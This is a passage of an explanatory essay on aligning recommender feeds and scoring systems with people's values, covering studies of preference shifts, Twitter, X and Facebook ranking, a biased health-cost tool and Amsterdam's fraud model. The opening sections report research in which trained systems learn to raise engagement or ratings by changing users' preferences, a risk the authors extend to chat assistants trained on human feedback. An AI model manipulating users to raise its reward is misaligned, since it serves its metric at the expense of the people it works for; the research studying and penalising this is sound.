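All these results come from simulations, and in the third one the researchers designed the readers to be changeable. The experiments show that a training method can increase a system's influence on its users, not that any company's feed has done so. Still, A/B testing resembles this kind of selection. A company that keeps whichever version of its feed has the best results after several weeks may be choosing one that succeeded by changing its users, even if the model inside predicts only the next click. Krueger and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

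As a remedy, the researchers rotated the programs through different copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly normal levels in the simple tasks but did not work well in the news simulation. They also point out that the problem can arise wherever developers train on human feedback, including for chat assistants, because a system could raise its ratings by changing what people like.

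In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences before a company releases it. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose. The model estimates the preferences behind each choice and how those preferences change. The company can then simulate how its users' preferences would develop under the new recommender and penalise the recommender if they depart from a course considered acceptable.

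Carroll and colleagues used two baselines, the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed with a feed of random items, which they call "natural" preference shifts. To measure the departure from each baseline, they took the items that users chose under the new recommender and calculated how much the same users would have valued them with the baseline preferences.

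The test used simulated people whose preferences shifted towards those the feed could easily satisfy. The table gives the average total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Optimises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
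| Optimises long-term engagement, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that optimised long-term engagement did best by the usual measure, but it did so by moving people to a narrow set of tastes. Judged by their original tastes, its choices had slightly negative value. Optimising immediate engagement had a similar but weaker effect, so a short-term objective did not fully solve the problem. The penalties largely prevented the change in tastes. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was 30 per cent lower than with the unpenalised long-term version, a drop many companies would not accept.

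The penalised recommender scores high in the last two columns partly because the researchers trained it on those measures. No company has direct access to people's preferences, so as a harder test the researchers trained the recommender using only their estimated model of users. Its total across the three columns was 15.52, compared with 16.05 when they trained it on the simulated people themselves. That is encouraging, but they had deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation, and they assumed that they knew how people choose among items given their preferences. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable or manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

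More data can't settle whether a person's earlier or later preferences should count when the person has changed. Someone who discovers cooking videos and becomes a keen cook would be poorly served by a feed that kept matching their earlier tastes. Carroll and colleagues accept this and call the initial preferences a very crude standard. But if later preferences were the standard, any change that left the person satisfied would count as good, including a gradual slide into watching gambling streams. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have lived with few opportunities may come to accept having little, which makes their contentment poor evidence that they have what they need.

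The random feed is meant to approximate a person who could see everything and choose freely. It is not neutral either, because people shown a random feed in the simulation also changed, drifting in the opposite direction from people shown the engagement-driven feeds. Carroll and colleagues respond by weighting all three sets of preferences equally, which they describe as hedging their bets. Choosing equal weights is a value judgement, as is choosing the weights in X's formula.

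It may be more promising to judge how a person changed than to choose one version of the person. Krueger and colleagues distinguish between removing a system's incentive to change people and giving it an incentive to keep them the same. They generally prefer removing the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments and evidence. But neither simulation represents arguments or evidence, so neither can show the difference between that kind of persuasion and the effects of repetition alone.

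### People who disagree with one another

Even if everyone had clear and stable values, those values would differ. A feed can show each person something different, but X's system mainly personalises the predictions. The weights are largely the same for everyone, so a reply counts ten times as much as a like both for a user who comes for arguments and for one who comes for peace and quiet. Letting people set their own weights would help with disagreements about their own feeds, but not when one person's feed affects someone else, for example by spreading a rumour about them.

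Where a single decision has to cover everyone, adding up preferences may not produce an answer. Suppose three equally large groups of users rank three kinds of content:

- Group 1 prefers politics to family news, and family news to sport.
- Group 2 prefers family news to sport, and sport to politics.
- Group 3 prefers sport to politics, and politics to family news.

Two-thirds of a feed's users might prefer politics to family news, two-thirds family news to sport, and two-thirds sport to politics. Whichever kind the feed puts first, a majority would then prefer another. A company can avoid this cycle by giving each preference a numerical strength and adding up the numbers, but then it must decide how one person's strong dislike compares with another's mild pleasure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on the work of Sen and the economist Kenneth Arrow to conclude that people's assessments of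 their own welfare don't combine into a coherent ranking for society unless someone also judges which values to pursue, and that this judgement will go against some people's values.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains chat assistants on people's choices between replies. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), it is designed mainly to match average preferences. This smooths over legitimate differences between groups, although developers may call it democratic. The paper attributes this to current incentives, since companies want products that behave consistently and work for large numbers of people. It does not object to research on systems that represent several sets of values. An average may represent nobody when people hold opposing views, as they do on abortion, though it may suit most people on a matter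 such as the length of a reply.

Gabriel separates the technical problem of getting a system to follow a set of values from the normative problem of choosing them. He compares six things a system could follow.

| Target | What the system does | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person literally says | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose, as when King Midas's food turned to gold |
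| Expressed intentions | What the person means | People can be misinformed or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour suggests they prefer | Many different preferences could explain the same behaviour |
| Informed preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to harm someone |
| Interests | What is objectively good for the person | One person's interests can conflict with another's |
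| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | People define it differently |

Feeds mostly follow revealed preferences, to which Gabriel raises several further objections. People choose things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, even in private, and some of these preferences are malicious. A system that automatically counted such preferences would restrict other people's freedom. Behaviour also provides little information about what people want in rare situations such as emergencies, when mistakes may matter most.

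*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also criticises preferences as the target of alignment. Carroll had already acknowledged that in his own simulations a "preference" was only whatever drove a choice at that moment, which poorly represents what someone wants over years.

The main argument for keeping preferences is that the alternatives give someone else power to overrule the user. Gabriel takes this argument seriously, and one attraction of values, the last target, is that they can combine the others. A system could follow a person's wishes within limits that protect other people. This resembles the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that people should be free to act as they like unless they harm others.

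Limits of this kind are awkward to express in a formula that maximises a total. Gabriel observes that reinforcement learning, which trains a system to collect as much reward as possible, resembles utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Many other moral theories hold that people have rights that no total can override. X's feed uses both approaches. A predicted report lowers a post's score, but enough predicted replies can make up for it. When a user blocks an account, filters remove its posts before scoring, so predicted likes cannot bring them back. A designer who regards something as a right should therefore protect it with a filter rather than a negative weight. The engineers' choice of method can thus favour some values over others before anyone has discussed which values the system should have.

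Gabriel responds to moral disagreement by proposing that we look for principles that people with different reasonable beliefs could accept as fair, rather than for the one true moral theory. People also disagree about what is fair and whose beliefs are reasonable, so the problem remains, but it may be more manageable, because people who will never agree on an outcome often accept the result of an election or a court case. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) draws on contractualism, a family of moral theories that judge rules by whether the people affected could agree to them. Some developers have also begun to ask the public directly.

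No agreement, however fair, could cover every situation in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare objectives to contracts, which are almost always incomplete. A buyer and a seller may agree on 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 without mentioning what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, and some things they do foresee would cost too much to write down or be impossible to prove in court. Designers of objectives have similar limits. They overlook side effects, run out of time, or want something nobody yet knows how to train a system to do. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in objectives are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

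Contracts nevertheless work fairly well because law and custom fill their gaps. An example from earlier research illustrates this. Developers reward a robot for carrying boxes across a room. One day a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward covers only boxes. A human worker whose contract also covers only boxes would walk around the vase. The worker knows that the employer, a court or the neighbours would treat breaking it as wrong, and might also feel ashamed.

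Adding "don't break vases" to the objective wouldn't solve the general problem. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will care about the vase, though those same people may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that designers can't write a community's norms into a system once and for all, and that the system must be able to find out which norms apply in each case.

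"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" appeared in 2018, when machines that could reason about such norms were a distant prospect. Today's chat assistants can explain sensibly why one should walk around a vase, so part of the technical obstacle has gone. A feed that ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted clicks and replies still cannot consider such a question. Contracts also work because the worker both knows the norms and expects a penalty for breaking them from someone other than the employer's own accounting system. When a feed's objective has a gap, the company usually decides how to fill it, and the company also sets the measure of success.

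## What engagement ranking does to users and to politics

Researchers have to measure a ranked feed's effects on people against an alternative, usually a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. This feed isn't neutral, because it favours accounts that post often. But it is a realistic alternative, because it contains only what users have signed up for and Twitter's users could switch to it.

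### What Twitter's ranking selected

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed in February 2023, a month before the company first published its ranking code. They recruited 806 American users through an online crowd-working site. Each installed a browser extension that covered the page so they couldn't read ahead, and recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed.

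Users then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If the tweet was political, they also judged whether it expressed hostility towards the opposing political side (the out-group) and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table shows the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations (SD), based on how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied. If ratings followed a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD would mean the average ranked tweet scored higher than about 68% of chronological tweets.

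| What users rated | Effect of Twitter's ranking (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards an out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's feeling about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feeling about their own side | +0.08 |
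| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The ranked feed left readers feeling more of every emotion the survey covered, including sadness and anxiety. Milli and colleagues had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, since companies tune their feeds to bring people back. The pattern was similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 label the tweets instead.

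The last two rows are the most relevant to the defence of engagement. Twitter's experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. But users wanted the ranked tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and wanted the ranked political tweets less. Both feeds drew on the same users' choices of whom to follow, so those choices can't fully explain the difference.

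Ranking by what users say they want could make their feeds more one-sided. Milli and colleagues simulated this by scoring each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1 (wanted), 0 (indifferent) or −1 (unwanted) and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents remained about as common.

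The pool had only twenty tweets, about half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and exposure to the reader's own side didn't rise.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. They also reacted to one tweet at a time, and if a tweet made them think slightly worse of the other party, that effect may have faded within the day.

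### Products people use but would rather not

Ratings of single tweets don't show whether people want to spend as long on social media as they do. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied this in *Digital Addiction* with a randomised experiment. They temporarily paid some people to use social media less, and allowed some to set limits on their own future screen time.

People who had received the payments continued to use social media less after the payments ended, which suggests that use is partly habit. The limits also reduced use substantially, which suggests that many people expect to use their phones more than they would like, because someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to set a limit. Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real* reports that both measures brought screen time closer to what participants called ideal and made them less likely to lose sleep because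 of their phones.

From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. A June 2026 policy brief by Allcott and colleagues, also titled *Digital addiction*, gives the share as about one-third. The evidence that people want to cut down comes directly from the experiment, but the percentage also depends on an economic model of how habits form.

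Users could still be better off with the product even if 31 per cent of their use is unwanted. In the potato-chip example with *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, a user wants 10 items. If unwanted viewing made up 31 per cent of the session, the user would see about 4.5 more items, and the gain from the visit would fall from 10 to 5.5, which is still a good reason to open the app. The 31 per cent estimate also covers social media use in general, and doesn't show how much of the problem comes from ranking and how much from, say, having a phone within reach.

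People can also be stuck with a product for reasons unrelated to willpower. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students, using real payments and a procedure that rewards honest answers. They asked students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed, and then how much they would need if the other participating students at their university were leaving too. Finally, they asked whether students would prefer that all the participants, themselves included, leave or stay.

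| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave when other participants also leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $28 | $10 |
| Share of users worse off because the product exists | 64% | 48% |

The figures are compatible because they compare different alternatives. A TikTok user values a month on the app at $59 more than a month as the only one off it, but at $28 less than a month with all the participants off it. Being off TikTok while others use it must therefore be $87 worse than everyone being off it. For Instagram the difference is $57. The effect of others' use can be measured directly for students without an account, who would pay an average of $67 to have the others leave TikTok and $39 to have them leave Instagram.

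Zuckerberg asked the Los Angeles jury why people would keep using a product that gave them a bad experience. They may keep using it because their friends do. An A/B test won't reveal this harm, because it compares individuals while everyone around them stays on the platform.

When Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, users wanted the apps to exist, which suggests that the students' earlier answers did not simply reflect a dislike of technology companies. Students also had to imagine a mass deactivation, and those asked about Instagram thought it had about a 45 per cent chance of going ahead. Those who thought it more likely valued the product's existence even less. Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media* uses a 2024 version of the study and gives slightly lower shares of users worse off, 60 and 46 per cent. The version that Bursztyn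 and colleagues published in 2025 keeps the main conclusion.

College students may be unusually sensitive to being left out, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to everyone. The trap doesn't depend on how a feed orders its posts. Even a feed that gave each user exactly what they wanted could make life worse for anyone who stayed away, which would pressure everyone to use it.

### Facebook's search for a better proxy

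In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing, which research suggested was worse for people's well-being. The change replaced one proxy for what people valued with another that was supposed to be closer. Zuckerberg said he expected time on Facebook to fall.

*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports a second motive, based on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

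Facebook called the new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without added text earned five, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that "significant" meant roughly five words or more, or a photo or video in a share or message. Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 if the people interacting were connected only through a group, and by 0.3 if they were strangers.

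The rule scored comments by length, regardless of tone, so a stranger's five-word insult earned 9 points (30 × 0.3), while a friend's like earned 1 if friends' interactions kept their full value.

In little over a month, Facebook had surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about who was interacting with them than about the type of interaction, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. But Facebook's data scientists also drew on experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. The final weights therefore reflected both what people found meaningful and what kept them posting.

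The change slowed the decline in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell as predicted, but according to a 2019 note cited by Metz, time spent looking at the feed rose. In repeated surveys in summer 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians noticed what the formula rewarded. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook about the success of a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Facebook's researchers then found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, for BuzzFeed and for other popular publishers.

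In April 2019 Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team had shifted from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80 per cent negative, and blamed the new ranking. Parties in Spain told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

Facebook staff proposed several remedies. One was to stop favouring posts that the model predicted would be reshared in long chains. Early tests reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health information. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if it substantially reduced MSI, the measure Facebook had adopted to improve on engagement.

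Facebook also reconsidered how much weight its ranking gave the "angry" emoji. The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show* reports that staff dropped a 2019 proposal to lower the weight of reactions, but in 2020 cut that weight to 1.5 times that of a like. Later that year they planned to reduce the weight of "angry" to zero. They also considered 0.5, and asked the communications team which number would be easier to defend in public.

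Critics have probably overstated the importance of the "angry" emoji. The Cato Institute points out that every reaction had the same fivefold weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". Arguments raised a post's score more through comments, which were worth 30 points each.

Facebook rejected the broader accusation. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change had not caused partisan divisions, which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, an engineering executive, said that people will exploit any optimisation and that a dedicated team worked to limit the damage. A spokeswoman told CNN that the company had tested MSI before launch and that it was no "sea change", since the feed had already used likes, comments and shares. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the newspaper of selective quotation and argued that the drawbacks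 of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits, but did not address the weights.

The documents are good evidence that Facebook's staff saw a problem and that the company weighed the fixes against engagement, but weaker evidence about the size of the effect on politics. BuzzFeed was losing traffic, parties have an interest in blaming someone else for their negative campaigns, and there was no comparison group of parties unaffected by Facebook's change.

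An ordinary A/B test of a new ranking would underestimate the harm if the ranking led publishers to write angrier posts. Publishers write the same post for everybody, so users who still had the old ranking would see the angrier posts too.

### A feedback loop in the laboratory

A laboratory experiment can let users and rankings influence each other from the start. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues showed Americans lists of ten news articles about the same event, published by outlets ranging from the far left to the far right. Participants clicked on one article and then said whether they would like or share it.

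The researchers first measured the habits of 432 participants by showing them randomly ordered lists of articles. Participants were about 9 per cent more likely to click an article for each step up the list, so they were roughly twice as likely to click the top article as the bottom one. They preferred articles from their own political side. Those with the most extreme views liked or shared about half of what they clicked, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

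Another 1,534 participants saw lists whose order changed in response to what earlier participants did. In the neutral version, each click earned an article one point, and everyone shared one ranking. The other version gave 101 points to a click followed by a like or share. It also personalised the list by ranking articles separately for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants, using only clicks from their own group.

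With that reward, a click is worth 51 points on average from someone who shares half of what they read, and 36 from someone who shares 35 per cent. Extreme readers therefore have more influence over the list that moderate readers on their side see next. Moderate readers click on what is near the top, which pushes those articles even higher.

Left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often than in the neutral version, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrist participants' clicks did not change significantly. The increase in extreme reading was not significant for climate change, and reading about gender policy did not become more polarised.

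The experiment shows that this loop can occur among real people who have done nothing unusual. It doesn't show how strong the loop is on Facebook or X, because a reward of 101 to 1 is very large and there were only three separate lists for each topic and version. The experiment tested the reward and personalisation only together, but D'Ignazi and colleagues varied them independently in simulations, where personalisation had the stronger effect on polarisation. They defined polarisation as the gap between what left-leaning and right-leaning people read, and did not measure what anybody believed afterwards.

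### Turning the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta and academic researchers tested chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram. The political content in users' feeds changed considerably, but the researchers detected no effect on users' political attitudes or on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own side and the other. Companion studies of reshared posts and of posts from like-minded sources also detected no effect on attitudes.

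In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues objected that Meta had taken emergency measures around the election to limit misinformation. They argued that the ranked feed in the experiment therefore contained less misinformation than usual, so turning it off would have removed less harm than it normally would. The objection limits what the Meta result shows about ordinary ranking, but it isn't evidence that ordinary ranking changes attitudes.

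Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, later tested switching between the ranked and chronological feeds in both directions, without X's cooperation. They followed 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Roughly three-quarters had been using X's default ranked feed, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers paid each person to use one of the two feeds, assigned at random, and about 85 per cent said they had mostly or always kept to it.

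| Outcome (SD) | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | no significant change |
| Investigations of Trump seen as unacceptable | +0.08 | no significant change |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | no significant change |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | no significant change |
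| Partisanship and affective polarization | no significant change | no significant change |

The shifts were modest but not trivial. About 25 per cent of people who switched to the ranked feed considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shifts occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the ranking off had no effect, and a small sample doesn't explain this, because that group was about three times as large as the group that switched it on.

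Gauthier and colleagues also collected the first 100 posts from both feeds for several hundred participants. The ranked feed had 20 per cent more conservative posts and 3 per cent more liberal posts than the chronological feed. It also had 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organisations. The difference in news posts may be partly because news organisations post constantly, which gives them a large share of any chronological feed.

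The researchers suggest that switching the ranking off had no effect because the ranking had already changed whom people followed. A user sees an activist's posts in the ranked feed, follows the activist, and still sees the posts after returning to the chronological feed. People who switched the ranking on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained about 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

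Another result fits this account. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 33 per cent of those who stayed on it showed what the study calls anti-Zelensky sentiment, compared with 41 per cent of those who switched to the ranked feed. Among people who were already using the ranked feed, the figure was 40 to 41 per cent, whichever feed they used during the experiment. These users may have changed in the same way years earlier.

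However, the two groups of users may have differed in other ways. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated, and although the asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for such differences, they could not rule out others, such as a stronger wish for control. Lasting follows are also probably not the whole explanation. Switching the ranking on raised the share of people who followed any conservative account by only 3.7 percentage points, half as much as it raised anti-Zelensky sentiment. Some people may have changed their minds because of posts they saw, even if they didn't follow anyone as a result.

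If the explanation is even partly right, the Meta experiment could have missed an effect that had already happened, because it tested only switching the ranking off. Milli and colleagues' chronological feeds would also have contained accounts that users discovered through the ranking, so their audit would underestimate how much the ranking had changed what people see.

Affective polarization did not change on X or in the Meta study. This does not fit easily with Milli and colleagues' finding that ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side. Momentary irritation may fade, or feelings about political parties may change too slowly for a study of a few weeks or months to detect. Those feelings can change, however. Re-ranking hostile posts on X shifted them, and people who left Facebook altogether in 2018 became less polarized.

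### When a shift counts as misalignment

Twitter's choice of political tweets is the clearest case of a feed failing its own users. Milli and colleagues compared what the ranking selected for users with what those users said they wanted, so the result doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of good content. The study describes the ranking as it was in 2023, and X has since rebuilt it.

The claim that engagement ranking has made whole countries more hostile has much weaker support. Experiments that switched ranking on or off found no such effect, and the leaked documents mostly record what political parties said about themselves. Neither kind of evidence can show how years of changed incentives have affected the posts everyone sees, so the claim is neither proven nor refuted.

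The rightward shift on X is well measured, but it is harder to tell whether it counts as misalignment. Friends and newspapers also change people's politics, so a change alone isn't evidence of misalignment. The direction of the change isn't evidence either, because a leftward shift with the same cause should be judged the same way.

It matters more whether users would accept how their views changed. Participants themselves chose to follow the activists, which suggests that they liked the posts. But the people whose views changed had earlier opted out of the ranked feed. When the experiment put them back on it, the feed showed them less than half as much news, and few of them could have known that.

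The company's intentions matter too. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argues that the ranking promotes whatever is engaging, which in that setting happened to be conservative content. An earlier study supports him, finding that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content long before Musk bought the company.

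If Quattrociocchi is right, X resembles Korinek and Balwit's example of a recommender whose operator never wanted its political effect. Better engineering would not help if an owner welcomed the effect. Either way, X's users vote, so the feed affects people who have never used it. Even users' full consent would therefore not show that the feed was aligned with society.

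## Decision systems that predict the wrong quantity

Decision systems score people to help decide who gets care, benefits or a job. Unlike a user who can scroll past a badly chosen post, someone who misses out because of a low score may never learn that the score existed. Developers build these systems by choosing a label, training a model to predict it, setting a cut-off and deciding what action follows from the score. Each step involves a judgement about whose interests count, even though it looks technical.

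### How a score becomes a decision

The label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and the choice of label determines what the institution treats as need, risk or merit. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) gives examples from hiring software: how many sales a sales representative makes, whether a flight attendant stays for a year, and how clients rate a tutor. Software that predicts only sales would rate a rude sales representative who closes many deals as an ideal employee.

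Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels in past records as closely as possible on average, but the predictions can still be bad for a small group. The records also lack outcomes for some people. A lender knows whether its borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. Wang and colleagues identify this as a weakness in the model used by the lending company Upstart.

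Any cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another. In 2015 a group including Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggested using predicted death rates to decide which patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, should get new hips and knees. They estimated that excluding the riskiest 10 per cent would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die within a year, and free those operations for others. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for every futile operation avoided. A more detailed calculation wouldn't settle whether that is acceptable.

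Finally, someone decides what action a score will trigger. A court that expects a defendant to miss a hearing could hold them in jail or send them a reminder. Wang and colleagues cite research that found reminders reduce missed hearings.

### Cost in place of need

The best-documented wrong label comes from tools that many American health systems used to find patients for extra-care programmes. These programmes have few places because they provide dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used tools. By industry estimates, companies and hospitals apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

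Unusually, the researchers could see the tool's inputs, scores and label, as well as the patients' later health. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used one year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

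The tool worked as a forecast of spending. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same scores. Based on earlier studies, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30 per cent difference in death rates.

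Obermeyer and colleagues traced this to spending. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of them had insurance, but insured patients can still lack transport, time off work or trust in doctors. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

A perfect forecast can produce this result. In an invented example, a model predicts next year's spending as $1,000 for each chronic condition plus half of last year's spending, and the programme admits anyone whose predicted spending exceeds $9,000.

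| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 4 | 4 |
| Last year's spending | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| Predicted spending | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Admitted to the programme | Yes | No |

If next year's bills come to exactly $10,000 and $7,000, the model has made no error. With the same past spending, patient B would need seven conditions to get in. Removing race from the data wouldn't help, because the spending figures already reflect the difference. If the label were the number of conditions, the two patients would tie, and the clinic would need another reason to prefer one of them.

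To measure the size of the problem, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table describes the patients above the 97th percentile under each model.

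| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, while the group's share of total spending fell by about a quarter. The abstract attributes the rise to 46.5 per cent to remedying the disparity, but changing the label alone would raise the share less. The simulation rearranged patients whose illnesses the researchers already knew, whereas a model has to predict illness from old claims.

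There were reasons to predict cost. The programme existed partly to save money, and when the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used tools, it too judged them by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients the new model predicted to be sickest would have made it 26.9 per cent.

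The researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which they do not name, and the company repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tested a label combining predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. They began an unpaid collaboration to build a better version for future release, but the study did not follow what hospitals later used.

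Other researchers have since used the case to look for ways to catch such mistakes earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that could identify the cost label as the biased one from 1,024 patient records, about 3 per cent of those available. People still have to supply the alternative labels that the method compares.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair fraud model

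Dutch authorities used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents claiming child-care benefits, and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 of fraud. The national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam was then developing Smart Check, its own model for welfare applications, and tried hard to avoid repeating the scandal. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reconstructs the project from code and data that the city released to journalists.

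The city wanted to investigate fewer people while catching more serious errors. More than half of its investigations into applications found nothing wrong, and an investigation can delay money that an applicant badly needs. Smart Check learned from the results of 3,400 past investigations, so its labels covered only people the city had chosen to investigate. Those results could differ from what investigators would have found among all applicants.

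The developers gave the model 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out gender, nationality and age. In the first test, in May 2022, it was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city then examined its human caseworkers and found that they had the opposite biases, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often.

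To correct the model, the data scientists gave less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors and more to those in which Western applicants had. The retrained model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often, and the journalists' analysis confirmed this.

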